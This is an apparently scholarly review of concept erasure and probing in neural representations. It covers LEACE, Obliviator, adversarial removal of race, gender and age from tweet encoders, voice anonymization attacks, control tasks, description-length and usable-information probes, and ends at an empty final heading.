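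| Group | Number | Profession coordinate before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Male nurses | 5 | +1 | +1.8 |
| Female surgeons | 5 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Male surgeons | 45 | −1 | −0.2 |

The average is now 0 for both women and men, as the theorem guarantees. But a cut at 1 separates male nurses from female nurses, and a cut at −1 separates male surgeons from female surgeons. Before the edit, the profession coordinate was identical for all nurses. LEACE itself introduced the difference between male and female nurses, because it had to offset the fact that most women in the sample are nurses.

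This conflict is not peculiar to LEACE. He and colleagues prove that if a task and an attribute are associated, no representation can be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class unless it loses all its linear information about the task. The argument is short. Suppose that male and female nurses have the same average vector m₁, and that male and female surgeons have the same average vector m₀. Then

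(average for women) − (average for men) = β (m₁ − m₀)

where β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses. In the example, β is 0.8. Overall guardedness requires the left side to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear probe can predict profession.

Someone who wants to remove gender must therefore decide which kind of leakage matters. If a recipient will know each person's profession anyway, what matters is whether the vector adds information about gender beyond that, which is a question of conditional independence. He and colleagues' variant, TC-LEACE, makes the average vectors for each gender equal within each task class. The representation can still reveal gender through profession, but not linearly beyond that.

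They tested LEACE and TC-LEACE on images rather than biographies. In one test, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor could easily miss this leak, because an attacker with only the erased vectors did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis. TC-LEACE restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, while keeping leakage within diagnoses close to LEACE's level.

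### Obliviator

Some erasers aim for statistical independence instead of equal averages. Obliviator measures dependence with HSIC, the kernel measure that is zero only under independence if the kernels are rich enough. Each round has two steps. First, Obliviator trains a small encoder network to lower the HSIC between the encoder's output and gender while keeping the output's HSIC with the original vectors high. If profession labels are available, it also keeps the HSIC with profession high. Second, it looks for smooth functions of the encoder's output that have zero covariance with gender but track the information worth keeping as closely as possible. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

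Akbari and colleagues tested the erasure with three networks with two hidden layers and seven support vector machines with radial basis function kernels (RBF-SVMs), which classify a vector by its similarity to training examples. They report the highest accuracy that any of the ten classifiers reached. On BERT's vectors, Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to about the majority rate, while the best earlier method stayed about 8 points above that rate. The last part of the erasure was the slowest, and without profession labels, going from 60 per cent accuracy to the majority rate took 324 of the 483 seconds.

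An experiment by Akbari and colleagues shows that relying on a single type of attacker can be misleading. They replaced the rounds with one encoder with four hidden layers. Neural network attackers then did no better than chance, but an RBF-SVM reached about 80 per cent. After the researchers compressed the vectors with Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the RBF-SVM. The compression cannot have added information about gender, so the networks had failed to learn a pattern that was already in the vectors.

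Simai and colleagues found that when Obliviator reduces gender accuracy to about 56 per cent, profession accuracy falls from 80.5 per cent to about 56 per cent without profession labels and 61 per cent with them.

### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai and colleagues use a simpler objective. An encoder e turns the vector x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from the code together with the gender label c. Training minimises

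average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to include it. The reconstruction term rewards keeping everything else, and the weight λ sets how strongly training penalises dependence on gender.

Their main theorem concerns the ideal outcome. It assumes that X = f(U, C), where C is gender, U is everything else, and f never gives two different pairs the same output. It also assumes that U and C are independent. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and the code Z is independent of C, then

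I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

so the code keeps all the information in U. The proof uses the fact that Z is a function of X. Since Z is independent of C, I(X; Z) equals I(X; Z | C), which is H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C). Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. Once gender is fixed, X and U determine each other, so H(X | C) = H(U | C), and the independence assumption makes this equal to H(U).

The assumption does not hold for biographies if U includes profession, because profession and gender are associated. In the example of the 100 surgeons and nurses, a code could record only whether each person is in the typical profession for their gender. This code is "typical" for 90 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, so it is independent of gender, and profession can be determined exactly from the code and the gender label together. The code therefore meets both of the theorem's conditions on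 it. But half of the people in typical professions are nurses and half are surgeons, and the same is true of the rest, so the code alone gives no information about profession. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that full erasure and full preservation can conflict when U and C are associated. When they increased the association step by step in a simulation, leakage stayed at chance, but the associated part of U was gradually lost.

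The theorem also says nothing about whether training reaches the ideal outcome, so the evidence for actual erasure has to come from tests. Fresh probes on the erased BERT codes gave these results:

| Probe | Gender accuracy (majority rate 53.7%) | Profession accuracy (80.5% before erasure) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with four hidden layers | 55.6% | 73.3% |
| RBF-SVM | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% |

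This is a far better trade-off than Obliviator's, with a loss of 5 to 7 points of profession accuracy. However, Simai and colleagues trained each configuration from five random starting points and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

The codes are still not independent of gender. With 10,000 held-out biographies, accuracy would typically vary by about half a percentage point by chance, and Pont and Garth's test set includes 8,136 surgeons and nurses alone. An excess of 3.1 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

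Even an accuracy of exactly 53.7 per cent would not establish independence. Suppose a code splits the biographies into two equal halves, one 57.0 per cent male and the other 50.4 per cent male. The best guess is "male" in both halves, so accuracy stays at 53.7 per cent although the code carries information about gender. Measuring the probe's cross-entropy would reveal this information.

Simai and colleagues also ran permutation tests of HSIC on two datasets of tweets, where the attribute to remove was race, inferred from dialect. On one dataset, they rejected independence in none of 20 tests with 1,000 tweets each, 4 of 20 with 2,000, and 13 of 20 with 5,000. Independent data would produce about 1 rejection in 20 at any sample size. The failures to reject with smaller samples were due to low power, and a researcher who had stopped at 1,000 tweets could have mistaken them for evidence of independence.

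### Is linear guardedness enough?

The best argument for the linear standard is that many later uses of a representation are linear. A logistic regression that screens job applicants uses its input linearly, and so does the last step of a language model, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. *LEACE* also cites evidence that networks store many features in linear subspaces, which suggests that erasing those subspaces may be sufficient. The guarantee is exact on the fitting data and covers every linear probe with a convex loss, so there is no need to search for a stronger one. LEACE is also fast. On the surgeons and nurses, Pont and Garth measured 0.03 seconds for LEACE and 93 seconds for Obliviator. Linear guardedness may be enough if the only user of a representation is a linear model trained in the usual way on similar data.

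Few representations are used in such limited ways. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used an example with four clusters to show that a second linear model can sometimes recover the erased label from the outputs of a linear classifier with several classes. A classifier for 28 professions has many more classes than their example needs.

A single ordinary network layer can also make gender linearly readable again. In the example with equal averages and different spreads, a ReLU unit replaces negative values of x with 0. Its average output is 0.40 for women and 1.20 for men, and a linear probe can use this difference. If a second unit does the same to −x, the two outputs add up to |x|, and a linear probe with the right threshold reaches the full 74 per cent accuracy.

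For deep networks, LEACE proposes concept scrubbing, which repeats the erasure at every layer to remove any linear signal the previous layer has recreated. But a transformer layer contains nonlinear steps, so it can compute a gender-dependent quantity and use it before the next erasure. Even after the last erasure, the vectors are guarded only against linear predictors.

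## Author attributes in tweets after adversarial training

LEACE and Obliviator edit vectors that a network has already computed. Adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues used for *LCIP*, instead trains the network, called the encoder, from the start to leave the attribute out. The encoder trains against a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. Even if the adversary ends up no better than chance, the vectors may still contain the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked for this by training a new network on the finished vectors.

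### The encoder, the adversary and the attacker

Their encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word. Its final state, a vector h of 300 numbers, is the representation. From h, a classifier c predicts a task label y. One task is to tell whether the tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and the other is to tell whether the tweet mentioned another user. (Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names beforehand.) The adversary predicts a protected attribute z from the same vector. It minimises its own cross-entropy loss, L(adv(h), z), while the encoder and the classifier minimise

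L(c(h), y) − λ L(adv(h), z)

The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises the encoder for the adversary's success. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets all three networks train in a single pass. The layer passes h forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient flowing back by −λ, so the encoder's updates make z harder to predict instead of easier.

For race, Elazar and Goldberg used a corpus with labels inferred from each author's words and location, with African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. They trained on 166,000 tweets and evaluated on 10,000. For gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over), they used a similar number of tweets by 436 people with hand-checked labels. They balanced every dataset on both the task label and the attribute, so a guess at the attribute is right 50 per cent of the time, even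 when the task label is known.

After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker from scratch on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 per cent accuracy and the attacker with 56.0 per cent. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7 per cent.

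| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training did reduce leakage, but for gender the reduction was only 1.6 points.

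### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The attacker was no larger than the adversary, so greater capacity cannot explain its success. In two later studies, even a simpler attacker recovered the attributes. The adversary in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) had two layers, but a logistic regression on the finished language-model vectors predicted the gender in patients' health records well above chance. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions correlated less and less with the attributes during training, but a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered much of the signal.

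The main difference between an attacker and the adversary is that the attacker's input stays fixed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) sets out the theory behind adversarial removal, which assumes that the adversary is the best possible predictor for each fixed encoder. The encoder can then raise the adversary's loss only by removing information. In practice, gradient reversal updates both networks together, so the adversary lags behind the changing encoder, and the encoder only needs to raise the loss for the adversary's current weights.

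A small example shows how adversarial training can fail. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the encoder output the number sz, and let the adversary guess the sign of w × sz. The adversary is right on every example when w and s have the same sign, and wrong on every example when they differ. Gradient descent on the adversary's logistic loss moves w towards the sign of s, while gradient reversal, with λ = 1, moves s away from the sign of w. With very small steps, w² + s² stays constant, so the point (w, s) circles the origin forever. If both numbers are small, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50 per cent over training. But unless s is exactly 0, the encoder's output reveals z completely, so a fresh attacker would be right every time.

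Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not fully removed author attributes even from its own training tweets, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalise. Attackers trained on the vectors of 90 per cent of those tweets reached 58.1 to 64.3 per cent accuracy on the rest. Rare words seem to be part of the explanation. The tweets that attackers labelled most consistently contained rarer words, whose own vectors may have been updated too few times to lose their association with one group.

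### Larger, reweighted and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained the encoder against two, three or five adversaries at once. The table gives the attacker's lowest accuracy for each kind of change.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
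| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Reweighted | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Multiple | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the changes, because each is the best of several noisy results. Increasing the adversary's capacity did not reliably help. With a 5,000-unit adversary, the attacker predicted age correctly 60.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no adversary. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50 per cent accuracy, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights, starting its training earlier, adding hidden layers and adding dropout brought no further improvement.

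Race was harder to remove when it was associated with sentiment in the training data. An attacker trained and tested on balanced data, so that it could not exploit this association, reached 60.6 per cent accuracy on the encoder trained with the standard adversary. Larger adversaries raised this to between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent, and using five adversaries lowered it only to 58.6 per cent.

### From accuracy to bits

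With 10,000 independent test items, an accuracy of 56.0 per cent is 6 percentage points, or 12 standard errors, above chance. The standard error of a 50 per cent guesser's accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points.

Accuracy also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose an attacker predicts a balanced binary attribute Z with accuracy a. Let G be its guess, and let E record whether the guess is wrong. Once G is known, learning E is the same as learning Z, so

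H(Z | G) = H(E | G) ≤ H(E) = H(a)

Here H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the binary entropy of a. Z has an entropy of 1 bit, and the attacker computes G from h alone, so the data processing inequality gives

I(h; Z) ≥ I(G; Z) ≥ 1 − H(a)

For race, this is about 0.010 bits at 56.0 per cent, 0.027 bits at 59.7 per cent and 0.050 bits at 63.1 per cent. The results in the first table imply at least 0.015 bits for age and 0.021 bits for gender.

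The true amount can be much larger. If h revealed the race of 12 per cent of authors with certainty and nothing about the others, the best attacker would be right about those 12 per cent and half of the remaining 88, or 56 per cent overall. But h would hold 0.12 bits of information about race, more than ten times the lower bound. The 56.0 per cent is also only one attacker's accuracy, so it sets no upper limit on what h reveals.

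Leakage was uneven across the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random starts and trained an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82 per cent. An average accuracy close to 50 per cent would therefore not show that every writer's race was hidden.

### New authors and new kinds of text

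The standard error above assumes that the test items are independent draws. That is a reasonable approximation for race, where the corpus covers 2.8 million users, but not for gender and age, where 436 people wrote all the tweets and an attacker may partly be recognising individuals.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested attackers on tweets by authors absent from the attackers' training data. Accuracy after adversarial training was 53.7 per cent for gender and 53.5 per cent for age. They then applied the same attackers to blogs, hotel reviews, social media posts and two other sets of tweets. Five of the eight results were within a point of 50 per cent, although age in blogs reached 55.1. Attackers on an encoder trained without an adversary also transferred poorly. They conclude that the gender and age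 leakage reflected correlations specific to one sample. They did not retest race, and they call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute.

Their objection weakens any claim that these encoders would reveal gender or age in general. It doesn't show that the vectors are independent of gender in blogs or reviews, because they trained no new attackers on those texts. A pattern learned from one sample may fail on another that has a different pattern.

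Leakage can also appear when the population changes. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that a fixed representation can be independent of group membership in one population and dependent on it in another, even if the populations differ only in how common an outcome is in each group.

### Does the lesson still hold?

*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for six adversarial methods meant to hide a person's gender and identity in motion-sensor recordings while preserving information about their activity. A score of 0 matches always guessing the most common class, and 100 matches the accuracy possible on unprotected data. For gender, the jointly trained adversaries scored between 0 and 18, and fresh attackers scored between 56 and 66. For identity, the adversaries scored between 0 and 7, and fresh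 attackers scored between 31 and 50.

The paper's own method, PASS, uses no adversary. It replaces each recording with one from a fixed set of 4,096, chosen at random with learned probabilities. Newly trained attackers scored 0 for both attributes on the sensor data and 4.9 for gender on photographs of faces. Any accuracy below that of always guessing the majority class counts as 0, so a score of 0 does not establish independence.

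Research on voice anonymization shows even more clearly how much the results depend on the attacker, because different teams attack the same systems. An anonymizer makes a recording sound like someone else while keeping the words. The attacker runs reference recordings of known speakers through the same anonymizer, then compares them with the anonymized recording. The usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. An attacker guessing at random would have an equal error rate of 50 per cent.

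In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams attacked seven anonymizers, and the best attackers' error rates were 7 to 18 points lower than the standard attacker's. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that the systems' ranking also changed, so weak attacks can mislead even when the goal is only to compare systems. The best anonymizers still offered moderate protection, with error rates above 25 per cent.

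Attackers have since improved again. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two anonymizers against the standard attackers of 2024 and 2026. The attackers' error rate fell from 30.3 to 14.3 per cent for one anonymizer and from 34.3 to 21.3 per cent for the other. They then added nearly inaudible noise to the attacker's reference recordings, which raised the error rate for the first anonymizer from 14.3 to about 45 per cent. The anonymized recordings were unchanged and held just as much information about the speakers, so the error rate rose only because the attack had become weaker.

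A good equal error rate is also weak evidence that other attributes are hidden. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) used simple attacks to recover gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymized speech.

### What makes an attack informative

Like any other test, a failed attack means little unless it had enough power to find a real leak.

An auditor should therefore freeze the encoder, train new attackers from several random starts, and choose among them using different data from those used for the final score. The adversary's own loss is not a substitute, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, uses this loss to check removal and reports a final value within 0.005 nats of chance (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Even that gap is not negligible, since it could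 correspond to 55 per cent accuracy on a balanced attribute.

The attackers should come from several families, since a kernel classifier detected a leak that neural networks missed after one version of Obliviator. Parikh and colleagues use logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. If the defence adds random noise, the attack should also use repeated observations of the same vector. *FairNVT* (2026) tests attackers that average 5 or 50 noisy copies. Averaging 50 independent copies reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of about seven.

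The report of an attack should state how many attackers the auditor trained, with which settings, and on how much data and computing power. Developers who attack their own systems have little incentive to search hard, and *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* recommends that competing teams develop the defences and the attacks. A plot of the attack's accuracy against training data and compute is more useful than a single score. If accuracy is still rising at the end of the plot, a larger attack would probably recover more information. If accuracy is flat at chance, the auditor can add a weak dependence of known size and check whether the attack detects it.

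When a system splits its input into two representations, the auditor should attack each one separately and both together, because two parts that each reveal nothing about an attribute can reveal it jointly, as when the attribute is their exclusive-or. *Kanade* (2026) reports such tests on speech codecs that separate the content of speech from the speaker's voice. On FACodec, an attacker identified the speaker 76.8 per cent of the time from the content part, 0.3 per cent from the voice part and 64.7 per cent from both. The two parts together hold at least as much information about the speaker as the content part alone, so the lower joint score reflects a weaker attack. The auditor should report the highest of the three scores.

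Information may also leak in only one direction. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) examines a codec whose room-acoustics part reveals little about the speaker, but whose speech part still reveals the room.

If a recipient might know the task label, the joint attack should include it too. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on balanced data, a guarded representation also makes predictions independent of the attribute within each task class. A representation equal to the exclusive-or of the task label y and the attribute z is a counterexample, because it reveals z only in combination with y. Parikh and colleagues found a milder version of this leak in real data, using a method that aligns the groups' distributions without an adversary. On the Adult income dataset, their probes for the protected attribute scored 0.58 from the representation alone (chance is 0.5) and 0.85 within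 outcome classes. On a Dutch dataset, the scores were 0.52 and 0.79, and the score within classes had been 0.77 before alignment.

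## Part-of-speech probes and the control task of random labels

An attacker on a finished representation should be as strong as possible, but researchers who use probes to study language models have often argued for weak ones. They worry that a strong probe might learn the task on its own, so that its success reveals little about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers on top of a context-free word embedding. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of tagged English text.

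### Random labels for each word

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "the" was assigned a verb tag, it was tagged as a verb in every sentence. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for ELMo's first LSTM layer.

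| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network's small advantage on the real tags may come from its extra capacity. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). The probe on the first layer may be more accurate simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

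The random tags are not independent of the vectors. Each word keeps the same randomly drawn tag, and the vector reveals the word, so 92.8 per cent accuracy reflects a real statistical dependence. If one instead shuffled the tags across all word occurrences, no probe could be expected to beat a constant guess on held-out data. The same problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite, so the paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels.

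### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. Let T be the tag, R the representation and q the probe's predicted distribution. The probe's cross-entropy H_q(T | R) equals the true conditional entropy H(T | R) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the prediction. This divergence is never negative, so

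I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the labels, so "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" recommends the most accurate probe available, however complex. The paper argues that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure.

They also object to rewarding selectivity. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that assigns the most frequent tag to unseen words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

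Hewitt and Liang had already replied to this in their own paper, noting that a strong enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves its whole input. Pimentel and colleagues accept this premise and assume that BERT's vectors determine the text, a property that Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for the hidden states of decoder-only models. A perfect probe would then reveal something only about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues leave it to others to define how easily a probe can extract information. Hewitt and Liang want to know whether the network has put grammar into a convenient form, while Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information there is. A claim of statistical independence concerns the second question.

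Pimentel and colleagues also show how much a strong probe can miss. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the best validation score. In English, the part-of-speech tag had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 bits remained given the BERT vector and 0.39 given the fastText vector. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. But if the BERT vector determines the word, as they assume, it also determines the word's fastText vector, so it must hold at least as much information about the tag. Sampling error aside, the best of the 50 probes on BERT must therefore have missed at least 0.13 bits in Turkish. In six of the eleven languages, the estimated information about the tag was no higher for BERT than for fastText.

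Comparing BERT with fastText is a control that changes the representation instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their tags, and a receiver has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the tags.

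Their online code splits the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first t₁ tags without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on those tags, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | vectors, probe trained on earlier blocks)

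A probe that needs few examples gives a short code. Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

On ELMo's context-free embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). However, the description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first LSTM layer, it was 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings on the embedding layer, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

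The online code is also a fair test for dependence, because each probe predicts only tags it has not yet seen. If the tags were independent of the vectors, no probe could on average compress them below their entropy. Even the random tags compress to well below the roughly 5,100 kilobits needed when all 45 tags are treated as equally likely. But a code that saves nothing doesn't establish independence. Voita and Titov note that mutual information limits how much a code can save, and the saving may fall far short of that limit. If the relation is complicated, the probe may need more data than the auditor has to learn anything useful.

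### Which nonlinear probes?

If linear probes are too weak and neural network probes can memorise too much, an auditor might want a probe of intermediate capacity. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a family of such probes from two requirements.

The first requirement is that a probe family be closed under affine maps (linear maps plus a shift), because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Under mild conditions, if two models with linear output layers give every input the same scores, an invertible affine map turns one model's final hidden vectors into the other's. Without closure, a property could look accessible in one model and inaccessible in another that behaves identically. The second requirement is that the family consist of all weighted sums of a finite set of functions, which limits its capacity. Among continuous functions, the only families that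 meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, which is 1 for linear probes.

Quadratic probes can detect the exclusive-or. Lee and Kondor embedded two binary variables in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could tell if the two were equal. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1 per cent and a quadratic one 100 per cent. But a polynomial probe of any fixed degree will miss some patterns. If 2N points are spaced evenly around a circle and labelled alternately 0 and 1, the labels change 2N times around the circle. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most 2d times around it, so a probe needs at least degree N. In tests with N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 were at chance, and probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points.

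Polynomial probes of higher degree need many more coefficients. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, like ELMo's, a full quadratic has about 526,000 coefficients and a full cubic about 180 million. A larger family of probes can also do worse on limited data. Lee and Kondor combined the scores of linear probes on a subject and a verb in the language model Pythia-410m to detect whether the two words agree in number. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.755 for a linear combination, 0.872 for a full quadratic, which overfitted, and 0.955 for a quadratic restricted to a single product of two linear scores.

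The affine argument is exact only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor say that earlier layers may have other symmetries, which could justify other probe families.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the choice of probe into the measure itself. Let V be a family of probes, each of which turns an input x into a predicted distribution f[x] for Y. Then

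H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[X](Y) over all probes f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the probe receives no input. The family must include probes that ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with normal errors of a suitable fixed variance, it equals R² times the total variance of the target. Independence makes usable information zero for every V. Zero usable information for one V is a form of guardedness, with log loss as the measure of prediction.

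Like guardedness, usable information need not obey the data processing inequality. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare representations and stresses that I_V(X → Y) and I_V(Y → X) generally differ. An auditor therefore has to test both directions before claiming that two representations are separate.

Usable information also makes some negative claims provable. Xu and colleagues give a bound on how far the usable information measured on a sample can be from its true value, and this bound shrinks as the sample grows if V is simple enough. For example, suppose all vectors in X and Y have length at most 1 and V contains linear regressions with weights of total size at most 1. With a million pairs, their formula puts the measured value within about 0.035 nats of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. Such a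 regression could extract at most 0.5 nats, so a measured value near zero would show that little is available to these probes.

This guarantee requires the best probe in the family. An optimiser can find it for linear regression, because the loss is convex, but neural network training may stop at a much worse probe, and the measured value may then be far too low. The guarantee also doesn't apply to other families. In tests on three datasets, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, and attackers from other families usually extracted more.

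### What one representation adds to another

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend usable information to ask what a representation R reveals about Y beyond a baseline B. They train one probe on B alone and another on B and R together. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which a probe that sees each word without its context tags 75 per cent of a sentence correctly, missing only a word used in its less common role. A probe on another representation, which encodes the tags of only such words, scores 25 per cent. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −50, as if the representation were useless. But a probe given both the word and the representation scores 100 per cent, so the representation adds 25 points.

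The method settled a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open. In the usual comparison with ELMo's embedding layer, the first LSTM layer led the second by 0.04 bits on a set of 17 part-of-speech tags. Conditioning on the embedding layer reduced the lead to 0.02 bits, so about half of the apparent difference came from information already available in the embeddings.

A conditional score of zero does not show that R and B are separate. If R is an exact copy of B, the score is zero for every property Y because R adds nothing to B, even though the two are completely dependent. Conditional probing tests whether R is redundant given B for predicting Y. To find out whether R and B are separate, one has to predict one from the other.

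### An encrypted copy

Let X be a representation rounded to 128 bits, such as eight 16-bit numbers, and let Y be X encrypted with a standard block cipher under a fixed secret key. Each value of X gives a different value of Y, so X and Y determine each other and I(X; Y) = H(X). If X has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely values, they share 100 bits of information.

A probe trained on a million pairs to predict Y from X faces the same problem as a codebreaker who has a million messages and their encrypted versions. A cipher is secure if no feasible computation without the key can distinguish its outputs on new inputs from random strings, even after seeing many such pairs. The probe will therefore get each bit of Y right about 50 per cent of the time. A permutation test with any statistic that is feasible to compute will also reject independence about as often as it would for unrelated data, since a test that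 did better would break the cipher. But a later layer with the key in its weights can predict every bit of Y from X.

Suppose instead that the system draws a new random 128-bit string for each input and outputs its exclusive-or with X. The output is then independent of X. Without the key, no feasible test on samples can distinguish this case from the fixed-key case, where the two representations share 100 bits. Tests that find no dependence therefore cannot establish independence here on their own, however many the auditor runs. The auditor also needs to know something about how the system computes the representations.

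The example requires X to have far more values than the sample can cover. If X had only a thousand values, they would all appear in the training data, and the probe could memorise the matching values of Y. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce strong encryption, so the example is a limiting case rather than a description of typical networks.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong goal for probing, since it doesn't measure whether a network has made information easier to use. That is reasonable for studying what a network has learned, but anyone who has to guarantee that information is absent must also account for encrypted copies of it.

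Usable information does not fully solve the problem either. If V contains every network large enough to run the cipher, one of them has the right key in its weights, so the usable information is the full 100 bits, even though training has no feasible way to find that network. With public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can compute the encrypted version from the original, but recovering the original requires the private key. To explain why usable information can be large in one direction and close to zero in the other, Xu and colleagues use functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

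### What controls can support

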